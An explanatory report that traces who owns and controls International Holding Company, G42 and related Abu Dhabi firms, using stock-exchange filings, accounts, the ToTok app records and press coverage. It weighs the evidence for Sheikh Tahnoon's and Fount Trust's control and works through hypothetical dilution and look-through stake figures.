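# Ownership links between International Holding Company, G42 and companies controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon

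## Sheikh Tahnoon, Royal Group and the owners of International Holding Company

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the country's president. He also chairs several of the emirate's largest companies and investment funds, including International Holding Company (IHC) and Group 42 Holding (G42). IHC, the largest company on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange, is a conglomerate with more than 1,000 subsidiaries in businesses from dredging and property to dairy farming and copper mining. G42, founded in 2018, is Abu Dhabi's main AI company and is not publicly traded.

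Royal Group, a private holding company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, holds about 61% of IHC. He also chairs MGX, an unlisted AI investment firm that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Mubadala is an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government. Its chairman is Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who, like Sheikh Tahnoon, is a brother of the president.

Sheikh Tahnoon chairs many of these companies, but companies with the same chairman can have different owners, so his position alone is not enough to treat them as a single group.

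### What it means to own a company, and what proves it

A shareholding is the number of shares in someone's name, usually given as a percentage of all the company's shares. Voting control is the power to win votes at the shareholders' meeting, and a shareholder's voting power can be much greater than their share of the money invested. If someone owns 51% of a private company that owns 61% of IHC, that person decides how the whole 61% is voted but has a claim on only about 31% of IHC's value (0.51 × 0.61).

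A chairman leads the board but need not own any shares. At IHC, the shareholders elect five directors for three years, and the directors choose a chairman from among themselves. According to IHC's *Corporate Governance Report* for 2024, the board had given the chairman and vice-chairman a power of attorney to sign for the company, its subsidiaries and its affiliates "in all matters", valid until 10 May 2026. This authority to act for IHC does not give the chairman ownership of anything IHC owns.

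The beneficial owner of a company is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if the share register lists other names. To identify that person, one traces the chain of holding companies up to a human being. A trust makes this harder because several people may count as beneficial owners. The trustees hold legal title to the property and must manage it for the beneficiaries, while whoever set up the trust may have kept some powers, such as the right to replace the trustees.

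The evidence on ownership and control varies in strength. A company register shows who legally holds the shares on a given day, but not on whose behalf. A company is accountable to its regulator for what it states in a stock exchange filing, but the filing may cover only large shareholders (IHC's governance report lists those with 5% or more). Accounts are the best source on control, because international accounting rules require a company to name its parent and whoever ultimately controls it. They are much weaker on small stakes, which can be combined into a total instead of listed separately. Press reports sometimes contain facts that no filing does, and a company's quoted answer to a reporter is good evidence of what the company claims. A percentage from an unnamed source deserves less trust than one in a filing.

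### Sheikh Tahnoon's posts

| Organisation | What it is | His post | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IHC | Listed conglomerate | Chairman | Since April 2020 |
| Royal Group | Private holding company | Chairman | Start date unclear |
| G42 | Private AI and cloud company | Chairman | Start date unclear |
| MGX | Unlisted AI investment firm | Chairman | In post by the end of 2024 |
| First Abu Dhabi Bank | Listed bank | Chairman | Since the merger that created the bank in 2017 |
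| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | Sovereign wealth fund | Chairman | Since March 2023 |
| ADQ | State holding company | Chairman | In post at the end of 2024; later position unclear |

Most of these dates come from the biography in IHC's 2024 governance report, which also covers Sheikh Tahnoon's government offices. He has been national security adviser since 2016. In December 2020 he joined the board of the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which oversees Abu Dhabi's finances and investments. Since January 2024 he has also chaired the council that sets policy and rules for AI and advanced technology in the emirate, where G42 and MGX are based.

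The biography does not mention First Abu Dhabi Bank or Royal Group, IHC's majority owner. In the same report, IHC classes Sheikh Tahnoon as an "independent" non-executive director. It gives the same label to Sofia Lasky, who chairs the audit committee and has spent 19 years at Royal Group. The only director it classes as non-independent is the chief executive, Syed Basar Shueb, who used to run PAL Group, another of IHC's large shareholders. IHC is therefore not using "independent" to mean independent of its main shareholder. The *Investor Relations* page on IHC's website lists Sheikh Tahnoon only as "Chairman" and three of his colleagues as "independent".

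In January 2026, the Abu Dhabi government made ADQ a subsidiary of L'imad Holding, a newer state investor. L'imad's chairman at the time was Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired ADQ at the end of 2024, but it is unclear whether he kept a role there or took one at L'imad.

### Who holds IHC's shares

On 31 December 2024, IHC had 2,193,539,885 shares. Only two shareholders, PAL Group of Companies LLC and Royal Group for Companies Management LLC, held 5% or more. One held 48.56% and the other 12.64%. Together they held 61.20%, or about 1.34 billion shares, worth roughly AED 544 billion ($148 billion) at the year-end price of 405 UAE dirhams (AED) a share.

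PAL Group does not carry the Royal Group name, but part of the case for counting its IHC shares as Royal Group's is that the two holdings together match Royal Group's reported stake. Al Sayegh's Reuters report on a new IHC subsidiary, *Royal Group assets to be transferred into 2PointZero, Abu Dhabi's IHC says*, put that stake at about 61%, and neither holding comes near that figure alone.

Apart from a small number of shares that IHC had bought back, the other 38.66% belonged to smaller holders. Individuals held 0.77%, and governments held 62,641 shares, or less than 0.003%. So although the ruler of Abu Dhabi created IHC by decree in 1998, the state held almost nothing in it directly. It may hold more through companies. UAE companies with less than 5% each held about 26% of IHC in total, and foreign companies held another 11.5%, but IHC does not break either figure down by owner.

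IHC makes one exception, for shares connected to its own directors. Three companies, Golden S Investment, Black Horse Investment and Lion Heart Investment, together held 93.8 million shares, or 4.3%. IHC describes each as a "company owned by Board Member" but does not name the director. If one director owns all three, their combined stake is just below the level at which IHC names shareholders.

These figures are two years old. IHC has continued to buy back its own shares and had spent AED 5.2 billion on them by June 2026. It estimated that AED 5 billion was equivalent to about 0.6% of its shares, so the buyback alone would raise Royal Group's stake by less than half a percentage point.

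### From Royal Group Holding to Fount Trust

The shareholder list shows only IHC's direct shareholders. The first note to the accounts in IHC's *Directors' report and consolidated financial statements* for 2024 identifies the ultimate parent as Royal Group Holding LLC. This is a different legal entity from Royal Group for Companies Management, which appears on the shareholder list, and it is evidently above both of the large shareholders in the ownership chain.

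The name had changed in IHC's *Review report and interim financial information* (2026), which covers the six months to 30 June and states that "Fount Trust is the Ultimate Parent of the Company." The auditor, Deloitte, signed its review of these accounts on 5 August. As Deloitte notes, a review is a lighter check than an audit, so the statement relies mainly on what IHC's management reported. The accounts also appear on the website of CyanConnode (2026), a British company that an IHC subsidiary had offered to buy.

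The general press reported the news about seven weeks later. On 21 September, *IHC confirms Fount Trust as ultimate parent after ownership restructure* (Essaid, 2026), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, reported that, according to IHC, its beneficial ownership had not changed. The company did not identify its ultimate beneficial owner. The Arabic daily Al-Ittihad added in *«فاونت تراست» الجهة الأم النهائية لـ«العالمية القابضة»* (2026) that the change was in the arrangements above Royal Group. By this account, Royal Group still holds a majority of IHC, and the trust is above Royal Group. It is unclear whether there are other companies between the trust and Royal Group.

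IHC's assurance is hard to check because the first note in its 2024 accounts also traced ownership only as far as a company, Royal Group Holding, and named no person above it. IHC has in effect told investors that its owner is the same as before without saying who that was. If the assurance is true, nobody new has taken over IHC. A family that moved its holding company into a trust, for instance to plan for succession, would produce this pattern of a new ultimate parent with the same people behind it, but so would other arrangements.

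Sheikh Tahnoon is the natural guess for the ultimate owner because he chairs both Royal Group and IHC, but the chairman of a family holding company may own all of it, own part of it, or run it for relatives. The trust deed, or a register entry naming the trustees and beneficiaries, would settle the question.

Such registers exist in Abu Dhabi, but it is unclear whether they cover this trust. Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone in the emirate with its own civil and commercial laws, has had its current rules since December 2022. These rules, the *Beneficial Ownership and Control Regulations 2022* (2022), apply to legal entities registered in the zone. ADGM's *Beneficial Ownership Guidance Note* (2026) has a separate section on identifying a trust's beneficial owners. However, the sentence on the ultimate parent in IHC's half-year accounts gives only Fount Trust's name, not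 its jurisdiction.

### Related parties, and whether IHC owns part of G42

A company's accounts are a second source of evidence about its connections, because international rules require it to report its dealings with related parties. For IHC, these include its shareholders, its directors and any business that they control or significantly influence. G42 and IHC have the same chairman, so one would expect trade between them to appear in these disclosures.

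IHC reports its dealings with related parties almost entirely as totals by category, and its related-party note for 2024 does not name G42. Revenue from related parties was AED 7.5 billion in 2024, about 8% of all revenue, up from AED 1.6 billion in 2023. The category that grew most was "entities managed by key management personnel", where revenue rose from AED 104 million to AED 3.1 billion. An entity in this category also had a loan of AED 1.65 billion outstanding to IHC's group, at 7% interest and due in 2033.

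Accounting rules count a company's directors as key management personnel, and Sheikh Tahnoon is one of IHC's directors. If G42 did business with IHC in 2024, that business could well be recorded in this category, or under "entities under common control", where revenue was AED 1.1 billion. But so could business with other companies that IHC's directors run, and the note does not show G42 separately from them.

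IHC's largest related-party balances by far are with a bank. At the end of 2024 the group had AED 31.9 billion in deposits and other balances with "a financial institution" and owed it AED 35.6 billion, more than half of the group's total borrowings. IHC does not name the institution. First Abu Dhabi Bank is an obvious candidate because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both it and IHC, but the shared chairman is the only evidence. Balances with Royal Group Holding, then IHC's ultimate parent, were much smaller, consisting of a loan of AED 33 million and a few million in other items. Royal Group controls IHC through its shares and lends it very little.

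IHC wrote in its 2024 governance report that it had conducted no related-party transactions worth 5% or more of its capital during the year. This seems inconsistent with the loan due in 2033, which was not in the books a year earlier. IHC's share capital is AED 2.19 billion, so 5% is about AED 110 million, and the loan is fifteen times as large. The two documents can both be right if the governance report covers the parent company without its subsidiaries, or if "capital" means total equity, which was AED 244 billion.

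The related-party note shows no direct shareholding by IHC in G42, but this does not rule one out, because a stake would appear elsewhere in the accounts, such as in the list of subsidiaries or the notes on investments. At the end of 2024, IHC reported AED 40 billion of associates and joint ventures and AED 85 billion of financial assets. Totals of that size could include a minority stake in a company that the accounts do not name.

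## How G42 gained its shareholders, 2018 to 2024

Unlike IHC, G42 does not have to publish the names of its largest shareholders, so most public knowledge of its owners comes from announcements of new investors, the earliest in November 2020. Less is known about who owned it in its first two years. BNN Bloomberg's *Dalio's Exit Terms at Bridgewater Said to Delay Abu Dhabi Plans* (2024), citing unnamed people, calls G42 a firm "set up by Sheikh Tahnoon", but a founder does not necessarily provide the money or keep the shares. The best evidence from the early period comes from an investigation into a messaging app.

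### The ToTok records

On 22 December 2019, The New York Times reported that the UAE government was using ToTok, a chat and calling app, to spy on its millions of users. The newspaper's sources were unnamed US officials and a classified intelligence report. According to Engadget's summary of the story, *ToTok app may be UAE spying tool* (2019), the app's official developer, Breej Holding, was thought to be a front for DarkMatter, an Emirati cyber-intelligence company.

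Gambrell (2020), reporting for the Associated Press in *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok*, looked up ToTok and Breej in the online database of ADGM, the free zone where they had registered. Their entries had disappeared after suspicions about the ToTok app emerged. They reappeared on the night of 31 December, after Gambrell asked about them, and a spokeswoman for the zone blamed a "data migration" problem. The restored records listed G42 as ToTok's only registered shareholder. G42 confirmed by email that it was "the registered shareholder in ToTok Technology Ltd."

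This is strong evidence of G42's holdings, but not of who its shareholders were. Even the ToTok stake is less simple than it looks, because the app's co-founder, Giacomo Ziani, told Gambrell that there was another substantial investor, whom he declined to name. Ziani and the register could both be right if G42 held some of the shares for someone else, or if the other investor lent money instead of buying shares.

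Bill Marczak, a researcher at Citizen Lab in Toronto, described on the cybersecurity podcast Malicious Life how he found the connection to Sheikh Tahnoon through directors' names. He noticed that Apple's app store listed a developer with an Arabic-sounding name, Breej, while Google's listed an address in Singapore. He traced Breej to ADGM and found its director, Hassan al-Rumaithi, in the register. Al-Rumaithi's date of birth in a voter registration record matched that of a martial arts fighter whom news articles described as Sheikh Tahnoon's adopted son.

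Marczak linked two more companies to the app through its software. ToTok Technology's name appeared in security certificates that the code used, and an earlier version of the app was called "Group 42 IM".

| Company | Connection to the app | Person in the company records | That person's other role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breej Holding | Developer named in Apple's store | Hassan al-Rumaithi, sole director | Sheikh Tahnoon's adopted son |
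| ToTok Technology | Named in the app's certificates | Osama al-Ahdali, sole director | Royal Group executive |
| ToTok Pte (Singapore) | Developer named in Google's store | Manoj Paul, sole shareholder | G42's general counsel |
| Group 42 | Sole registered shareholder of ToTok Technology | Hamad Khalfan al-Shamsi, sole director | Public relations manager in Sheikh Tahnoon's office |

The matching birthday makes the identification of al-Rumaithi fairly secure. Gambrell relies on Marczak for the jobs of al-Shamsi and al-Ahdali, and does not say how Marczak established them. Royal Group did not respond to a request for comment. If Marczak was right, a Royal Group executive was the only director of a company whose only registered shareholder was G42. That would be a close working connection between the two groups, but Royal Group could have provided the director without owning any of G42.

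Malicious Life states that Group 42 changed its name to Breej Holding in 2019. This looks like a mistake, since the register listed different directors for the two companies and G42 was still answering questions under its own name.

Some of G42's early business may have come from DarkMatter. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had for years run a DarkMatter subsidiary called Pegasus. Gambrell found that G42's website listed a subsidiary called PAX AI, the name Pegasus then used. According to Marczak, G42 apparently received the unit when the UAE authorities reorganised DarkMatter. G42 told the Associated Press that it had "no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever". The terms of any takeover are unknown, but DarkMatter's owners could have received G42 shares in return.

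### Mubadala, Silver Lake and Microsoft

Mubadala announced on 2 November 2020 that it was taking a minority stake in G42 and that G42 was acquiring two Mubadala companies, Injazat and Khazna. Injazat sold cloud, cybersecurity and other digital services, and Khazna ran data centres. *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*, Khan's report in The National, gives no percentage, price or valuation. Mubadala appears to have paid with the two companies instead of cash, which makes its stake especially hard to estimate, because doing so requires the values of Injazat and Khazna as well as that of G42.

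Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, was on G42's board by April 2021. The register had shown only one director at the start of 2020, so he must have joined between those dates. His seat probably came with the investment, though Khan's report does not mention a board seat.

The American private equity firm Silver Lake followed with an investment on 14 April 2021. In its press release, Silver Lake (2021) called the investment "substantial" but did not disclose the terms. The Wall Street Journal reported that the firm invested about $800 million for a minority stake, as Sharma noted at the time in *Silver Lake invests in Abu Dhabi’s AI and cloud computing company G42*. The percentage acquired and G42's valuation were not published. This deal explicitly included a board seat, which went to Silver Lake's co-chief executive, Egon Durban.

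Silver Lake already had ties to Mubadala when it invested in G42. Seven months earlier, Mubadala had put $2 billion into a 25-year investment partnership with Silver Lake and bought a minority stake in the firm itself, according to Sharma. Mubadala may therefore have a small indirect interest in G42 on top of its direct one. Calculating its look-through stake, which is the sum of the two, would require knowing the size of Mubadala's and Silver Lake's direct stakes in G42, which Silver Lake fund bought the shares, and who had money in that fund.

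In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, under security conditions that the US government had helped to shape. Microsoft's president and vice-chair, Brad Smith, joined the board. The companies did not disclose what percentage of G42 Microsoft would own. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*, which covers a later meeting, describes Microsoft as a "minority shareholder".

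The same account includes a much larger figure, a "US$15.2 billion strategic investment by Microsoft". The Abu Dhabi Media Office describes this money as a commitment to AI and cloud infrastructure in the UAE and does not mention any new purchase of shares, so the figure should not be taken as the price of Microsoft's G42 shares.

### Ray Dalio and G42's own list of investors

In November 2026, G42 named four investors on its website. They were Mubadala, Silver Lake, Microsoft and the Dalio Family Office, which manages the money of Ray Dalio, the American founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. The list did not include the investors' percentage stakes, when they invested or how much.

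Dalio's stake became public in October 2024 through a Bloomberg story, which Advisor Perspectives carried as *Dalio, G42 Shelve Investment Venture* (2024). Bloomberg reported that his family office and G42 had dropped a plan to start an asset management company together, partly over whether he could use Bridgewater's intellectual property. Some of Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said that the family office owned part of G42. G42 and the family office declined to comment. G42's website now confirms the holding, but it is unclear when the family office acquired it, at what price, and whether it bought new shares or someone else's.

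All three institutional investors from 2020 to 2024 are still on the list, so there is no sign that any of them has sold its entire stake. They could have bought or sold some shares without changing the list. MGX, IHC, Royal Group and Sheikh Tahnoon are not on it.

### Who sits on the board

The official account of the November 2025 meeting names the chairman and six other directors.

| Director | Main post | Whom he appears to represent | First appearance on the board |
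| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheikh Tahnoon | Chairman of G42 | Unclear, because any shareholding is undisclosed | By April 2021 |
| Peng Xiao | Chief executive of G42 | Management | By April 2021 |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Chief executive of Mubadala | Mubadala | By April 2021 |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairman of the Abu Dhabi Department of Finance | Probably the Abu Dhabi government | By April 2021 |
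| Egon Durban | Co-chief executive of Silver Lake | Silver Lake | April 2021 |
| Brad Smith | President and vice-chair of Microsoft | Microsoft | 2024 |
| Martin Edelman | General counsel of G42 USA | Probably management | By November 2025 |

Al Mubarak, Durban and Smith are each clearly linked to a shareholder. Al Zaabi's link is less clear. His department is not among G42's named investors, so either it has an undisclosed interest or he sits on the board as a senior official. The Circuit's *G42 board plots AI strategy with Microsoft's Smith at the table* also described him in November 2024 as chairman of Etisalat, the state-controlled telecoms company now called e&. Edelman, a partner at the American law firm Paul Hastings, attended the meeting covered in that article as G42's group counsel. None of the published descriptions connects Edelman to a shareholder.

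Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42's final board meeting of 2024* (2024), a report from the state news agency, lists Dalio as a board member, but a list from a year later does not. He has probably left, although the lists are not reliable enough to be sure, because both introduce the names with "including" and the 2024 one omits Peng Xiao, who had been a director since at least 2021.

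Sheikh Tahnoon is the only member of G42's board who comes from IHC or Royal Group. Three investors now have senior executives on the board, whereas during the ToTok period G42's only director apparently worked in Sheikh Tahnoon's office. The board seats don't show how many votes each investor has as a shareholder, or whether any of them can veto decisions, a right that large minority investors often negotiate.

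### Is Sheikh Tahnoon the controlling shareholder?

Descriptions of G42 online sometimes call Sheikh Tahnoon its controlling shareholder, citing two news stories. Reuters' *Mubadala-backed AI firm G42 sets up $10 bln tech fund*, from August 2022, calls him G42's chairman where it describes his position, and does not mention shares there. The headline of a March 2023 Bloomberg story about a purchase of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, calls the buyer the "UAE Spy Chief's Firm".

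A headline like that is weak evidence of ownership. Bloomberg's story on Dalio also calls G42 Sheikh Tahnoon's firm, but later says only that he oversees it. The same story, as Advisor Perspectives reproduced it, refers to his "$1.5 trillion empire". That total almost certainly includes the $993 billion Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which he does not personally own, so "his" can simply mean "under his direction".

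It is unclear who first called Sheikh Tahnoon G42's controlling shareholder, or whether that writer had seen a share register, spoken to someone who had, or inferred it from his position. G42 has not clarified the matter. Its list of investors does not include him, and the official accounts of its board meetings call him chairman.

His absence from the list is not good evidence that he owns nothing. G42 describes the four as investors who have powered its growth, which might not include a founder who had held shares from the start. Someone must have owned the company before Mubadala invested, and unless that was Dalio, the list leaves that owner out.

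Spear's' *Abu Dhabi's $275 billion secret* instead calls G42 a "technology subsidiary" in a passage about IHC. If that were correct, IHC would control G42 and would have to include G42's revenue and debts in its accounts. G42's list of investors doesn't support this, though it also doesn't identify the founding owner. The magazine most likely assumed that one company owned the other because they share a chairman.

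The case that Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42 in practice is stronger. He has chaired it since at least April 2021, and before that its only director was apparently on his staff. Bloomberg's sources say he set it up. The early records also link G42 more closely to his private office and Royal Group than to a state fund, which makes it plausible that he, his family or a company under his control held the original shares. But the evidence of who ran G42 doesn't settle who owned it, because the state could have been the original owner and put him in charge, as it has done at the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority.

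### Why the remaining shares cannot be allocated

Even if Sheikh Tahnoon was the original owner of G42, the share he would have left cannot be calculated from public information, which lacks a valuation of the company and the amount Mubadala paid. When an investor buys new shares, its percentage is the amount it pays divided by the company's value after the investment. Silver Lake's reported $800 million would have bought 20% of G42 at a value of $4 billion, 10% at $8 billion or 5% at $16 billion. Microsoft's $1.5 billion would have bought 10% at $15 billion or 5% at $30 billion.

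Each issue of new shares also reduces the percentage that earlier shareholders hold. Silver Lake's money was to pay for G42's expansion, which suggests that G42 issued new shares to it. Suppose that one founder owned all of G42 in October 2020, and that Mubadala, Silver Lake and Microsoft each received new shares equal to the same percentage of the enlarged company. These are invented percentages, and the example leaves out Dalio:

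| New investor's stake at each step | Founder's stake after all three |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 72.9% |
| 20% | 51.2% |
| 25% | 42.2% |

Every row is consistent with the companies' announcements, since each new shareholder has a minority stake. In the last row the founder no longer has a majority, but could still control G42 if the other shareholders did not vote together or if the founder's shares carried extra votes. The actual ownership could differ even more from the example, because G42 may have had several original owners and its employees may also hold shares.

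An entry in ADGM's company register naming G42's shareholders, like the one Gambrell found for ToTok, would resolve much of this. If the largest shareholder is another company, the next place to look would be the beneficial ownership records that ADGM requires. ADGM's current rules replaced a set from 2018, the year G42 was founded, so G42 has been subject to such rules for most or all of its existence. It is unclear whether the public can see G42's filings.

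## Companies and funds the groups own together, 2022 to 2026

The clearest public statement about who controls G42 comes from its subsidiary Space42, a satellite and mapping company listed in Abu Dhabi. In its *Pro forma Financial Information and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, Space42 names G42 as its "parent company and controlling party" and says that "the Ultimate Parent Entity is Fount Trust." IHC names the same trust as its ultimate parent.

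Common control is much better evidence of a link between G42 and IHC than their shared chairman. It makes them sister companies, even if IHC owns none of G42. The trust's percentage of G42 is still unclear, because under accounting rules a shareholder can be the controlling party with less than half of the votes.

Space42's directors approved these accounts on 25 February 2026, more than five months before Deloitte signed its review of IHC's half-year accounts. Fount Trust was therefore above G42 by February 2026, but it is unclear since when. Presight, another listed subsidiary of G42, names G42 as its parent and controlling party in a note in its *Reports and consolidated financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2025*, without mentioning the trust there.

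When G42 and IHC both own shares in a company, the same trust is at the top of both ownership chains. The Abu Dhabi government owns Mubadala and the state oil company, ADNOC, which also appears in the table.

| Company | G42 | Mubadala | IHC | Other named shareholders | Date of figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presight | 68.4% | None listed | 15.0% | ADNOC affiliate, 4.0% | After September 2025 |
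| M42 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No figures |
| AIQ | Through Presight | None listed | Through Presight | Presight, 51%; ADNOC, 49% | December 2025 (Presight); May 2024 (ADNOC) |
| Space42 | 41.6% | 29.0% | 8.1% | None above 5% | 31 December 2025 |
| Khazna | Majority | None listed | None listed | MGX and Silver Lake, minority stakes | 2025 |

### Bayanat and Presight

IHC bought shares in two G42 companies when they listed on the stock exchange. Bayanat, a mapping company, sold 571 million shares in October 2022, and Presight, a data analytics company, sold 1.36 billion in March 2023. According to Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi's G42 to launch IPO for second subsidiary presight.ai* (2023), IHC was a cornerstone investor in both, which means it committed in advance to buying a block of shares.

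IHC almost certainly bought 15% of the whole company in Presight's share offer. The shareholder table on Presight's website lists 841,302,000 shares, exactly 15% of the total, under International Tech Group, an IHC affiliate. Presight (2023) offered only 24.24% of its shares, so IHC would have taken about 62% of the offer, for AED 1.13 billion ($307 million). Derhally (2023), in *Presight AI IPO*, described the stake as a "15 per cent cornerstone investment in the offering", which sounds like 15% of the shares on sale.

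The demand figures are consistent with this. Other investors placed orders for AED 94.9 billion of shares, which Presight said was 136 times the amount available to them. This implies that amount was about AED 700 million, or 38% of the AED 1.82 billion offer.

IHC's chief executive, Syed Basar Shueb, told a newspaper that the purchase would help IHC build a diversified portfolio and that the company wanted to invest more in technology. After the listing, outside investors held only about 9% of Presight.

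In September 2025, G42 sold 118 million Presight shares for about $100 million, which reduced its stake from 70.5% to 68.4% (G42, 2025). Before the sale, G42 said it wanted to attract more international investors and increase the number of publicly traded shares as Presight prepared to join a FTSE index. G42 and IHC still hold 83.4% of Presight between them.

### M42 and AIQ

M42 is a healthcare company that G42 and Mubadala created in 2023 by combining their health businesses. Both presumably received shares in return, but the split is unclear.

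ADNOC originally owned 60% of AIQ, which makes AI software for oil and gas fields, and G42 owned 40%. Gulf News' *ADNOC, G42 and Presight reveal new AIQ ownership structure* describes the new structure the companies announced in May 2024. ADNOC gave up 11% of AIQ in exchange for 4% of Presight, which came from G42's holding. Presight bought 51% of AIQ, and ADNOC kept 49%. The stated aim was to combine AIQ's knowledge of the energy industry with Presight's data analytics and access to foreign markets.

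The share exchange valued AIQ at more than $1.4 billion, which would make 51% worth about $714 million. But Presight records a cash payment of only AED 1.28 billion ($347 million) for AIQ in 2024, after deducting the cash AIQ held. That deduction may explain part of the gap, and so may a payment still owed at year-end. The companies may also have agreed a lower price for the cash purchase than the share exchange implied.

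Under the new structure, Presight has the majority of AIQ's votes and treats it as a subsidiary, although ADNOC may have about 51% of the financial interest. ADNOC owns 49% of AIQ directly and, if it owns all of the affiliate that holds its Presight shares, about another 2% through Presight (4% of Presight's 51% stake).

### Space42 and Mubadala's look-through stake

Space42 was formed on 1 October 2024, when Bayanat merged with Yahsat, a satellite operator. Bayanat began as the survey department of the UAE's armed forces and by then was majority-owned by G42, while Yahsat was a Mubadala subsidiary, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Bayanat and Yahsat to merge* (2023). The companies expected the merger to increase revenue and bring economies of scale, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Bayanat and Yahsat to form MENA's first AI-powered space technology company*.

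Bayanat merged with Yahsat by issuing 2.19 billion new shares to Yahsat's shareholders, so no shareholder had to pay cash, and changed its name to Space42. Bayanat's existing shareholders kept 54% of the enlarged company, and Yahsat's received 46%. Simply Wall St's *Space42 Ownership* (2026) lists 385.7 million shares for IHC. These would have been 15% of Bayanat before the merger, the same proportion that IHC bought of Presight, and would be 8.1% of Space42 (15% of 54%).

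According to Space42's *Governance Report 2025*, Group 42 Holding owned 41.6% of the company at the end of 2025, Mamoura Diversified Global Holding owned 29.0%, and International Tech Group owned 8.1%. Aletihad (2026) identifies Mamoura as a Mubadala affiliate and International Tech Group as an IHC affiliate. These stakes almost exactly match the 42%, 29% and 8% that the companies had forecast in 2023, as SatNews (2023) reported.

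The three together hold 78.7%, but they are not a single bloc. G42 and IHC, which both have Fount Trust above them, hold 49.7%. If they voted together, they would win any simple majority vote with turnout below about 99%. This may help explain why Space42 treats G42 as its controlling party even though G42 holds less than half the shares. However, IHC has its own board and outside shareholders and does not have to vote with G42.

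Mubadala's financial interest in Space42 is larger than 29%, because it also owns part of G42. To calculate its look-through stake, one multiplies G42's 41.6% by Mubadala's share of G42 and adds the result to 29%. Mubadala's share of G42 is not public, so both percentages in the first column are hypothetical:

| Mubadala's share of G42 (hypothetical) | Indirect stake in Space42 | Look-through stake | Share of votes |
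| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.1% | 31.1% | 29% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 37.3% | 29% |

The last column does not change because G42 votes all of its Space42 shares as one block. Mubadala's chief executive sits on G42's board and can argue for Mubadala's view there, but Mubadala cannot cast a fifth of G42's votes separately. The look-through figure shows roughly how much Mubadala would gain or lose if Space42's value changed.

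Space42's accounting for the merger also suggests that someone other than the Abu Dhabi government controls G42. Space42 treated the merger as an ordinary acquisition under IFRS 3, the international accounting standard for business combinations, which excludes mergers between companies that the same party controls. The government controlled Yahsat through Mubadala. If the government had also controlled G42, IFRS 3 would not have applied. This fits with Fount Trust being a private family trust, although Space42 does not describe the trust.

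Space42 still earns most of its revenue from government entities, which provided $434 million of its $577 million in 2025. Revenue from "entities under common control", the category that would include other companies under the same owner, was only $370,000.

Executives from G42 and Mubadala sit together on the seven-member board:

| Space42 director | Position at G42 or Mubadala | Other relevant seats |
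| --- | --- | --- |
| Mansoor Al Mansoori, chairman | Chief executive of G42 International | Vice-chairman of Presight; director of e& |
| Kiril Evtimov | G42's chief technology officer during 2025 | Director of Presight |
| Bakheet Al Katheeri, vice-chairman | Head of Mubadala's UAE investments | Director of Mubadala Energy |
| Ismail Abdulla | Head of Clusters at Mubadala | Managing director of Strata |
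| Maryam AlMheiri | None listed | Director of 2PointZero Group, an IHC company |

Space42 classes both Mubadala executives and AlMheiri as independent, a label that IHC uses just as loosely.

### Khazna and MGX

G42 acquired the data centre company Khazna from Mubadala in 2020. The following year, G42 and the telecoms group e& merged their data centre businesses, making e& a part-owner of Khazna. In February 2025, e& agreed to sell its 40% stake for $2.2 billion, which valued Khazna at $5.5 billion. MEED later reported that MGX and Silver Lake had become minority shareholders and that G42 still held the majority.

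It is unclear how the buyers divided the 40%, or whether G42 kept some of it. Silver Lake now has an interest in Khazna both directly and as a shareholder in G42. G42 may also have both a direct and an indirect interest, if it owns part of MGX.

e& made a gain of $1.4 billion on the sale, before tax and a government royalty, and planned to use the proceeds to reduce its debt. Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Alnaqbi, expected the new investors to speed up expansion abroad. Jassem Al Zaabi, a G42 director, was chairman of e& in November 2024, three months before the agreement. It is unclear whether he took part in e&'s decision, which is important to know because of this overlap, though the overlap does not show that the price was unfair.

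MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, and vice-chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, come from its founding partners, G42 and Mubadala respectively.

No breakdown of MGX's ownership between Mubadala, G42 and the government appears to be public. G42 was a founding partner, but this does not prove that it owns shares, because a founding partner may contribute expertise or deals without receiving any. People usually describe MGX as state-owned, which would be only partly accurate if G42 held shares, because G42 has private shareholders.

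MGX has since begun to manage other investors' money. In June 2026, it raised $49 billion through an AI fund, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*, and was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets. Investors in such a fund normally own a share of its investments and leave decisions to the manager, so the new money probably did not change who owns or controls MGX. But when MGX buys part of a company, some of the financial interest may now belong to outsiders.

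### How Lunate moved into IHC

In early 2024, IHC announced that it would receive a new holding company called 2PointZero, with expected assets of more than AED 100 billion ($27 billion). Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Royal Sets Up New Firm to Hold $27 Billion* (2024) describes its holdings as "portions of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan's sprawling empire". They included a mining company, a crypto-mining business, the Egyptian financial group Beltone and Chimera Investments, a private investment firm within Royal Group.

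Chimera brought with it a majority stake in Lunate, an asset manager. Lunate manages more than $108 billion, according to the announcement in TRENDS MENA's *IHC announces formation of 2PointZero*. This is four times 2PointZero's stated assets, which is possible because an asset manager mostly invests its clients' money. Buying Lunate would give IHC a claim on Lunate's fees and profits, but not on the $108 billion. It is unclear who owns the rest of Lunate.

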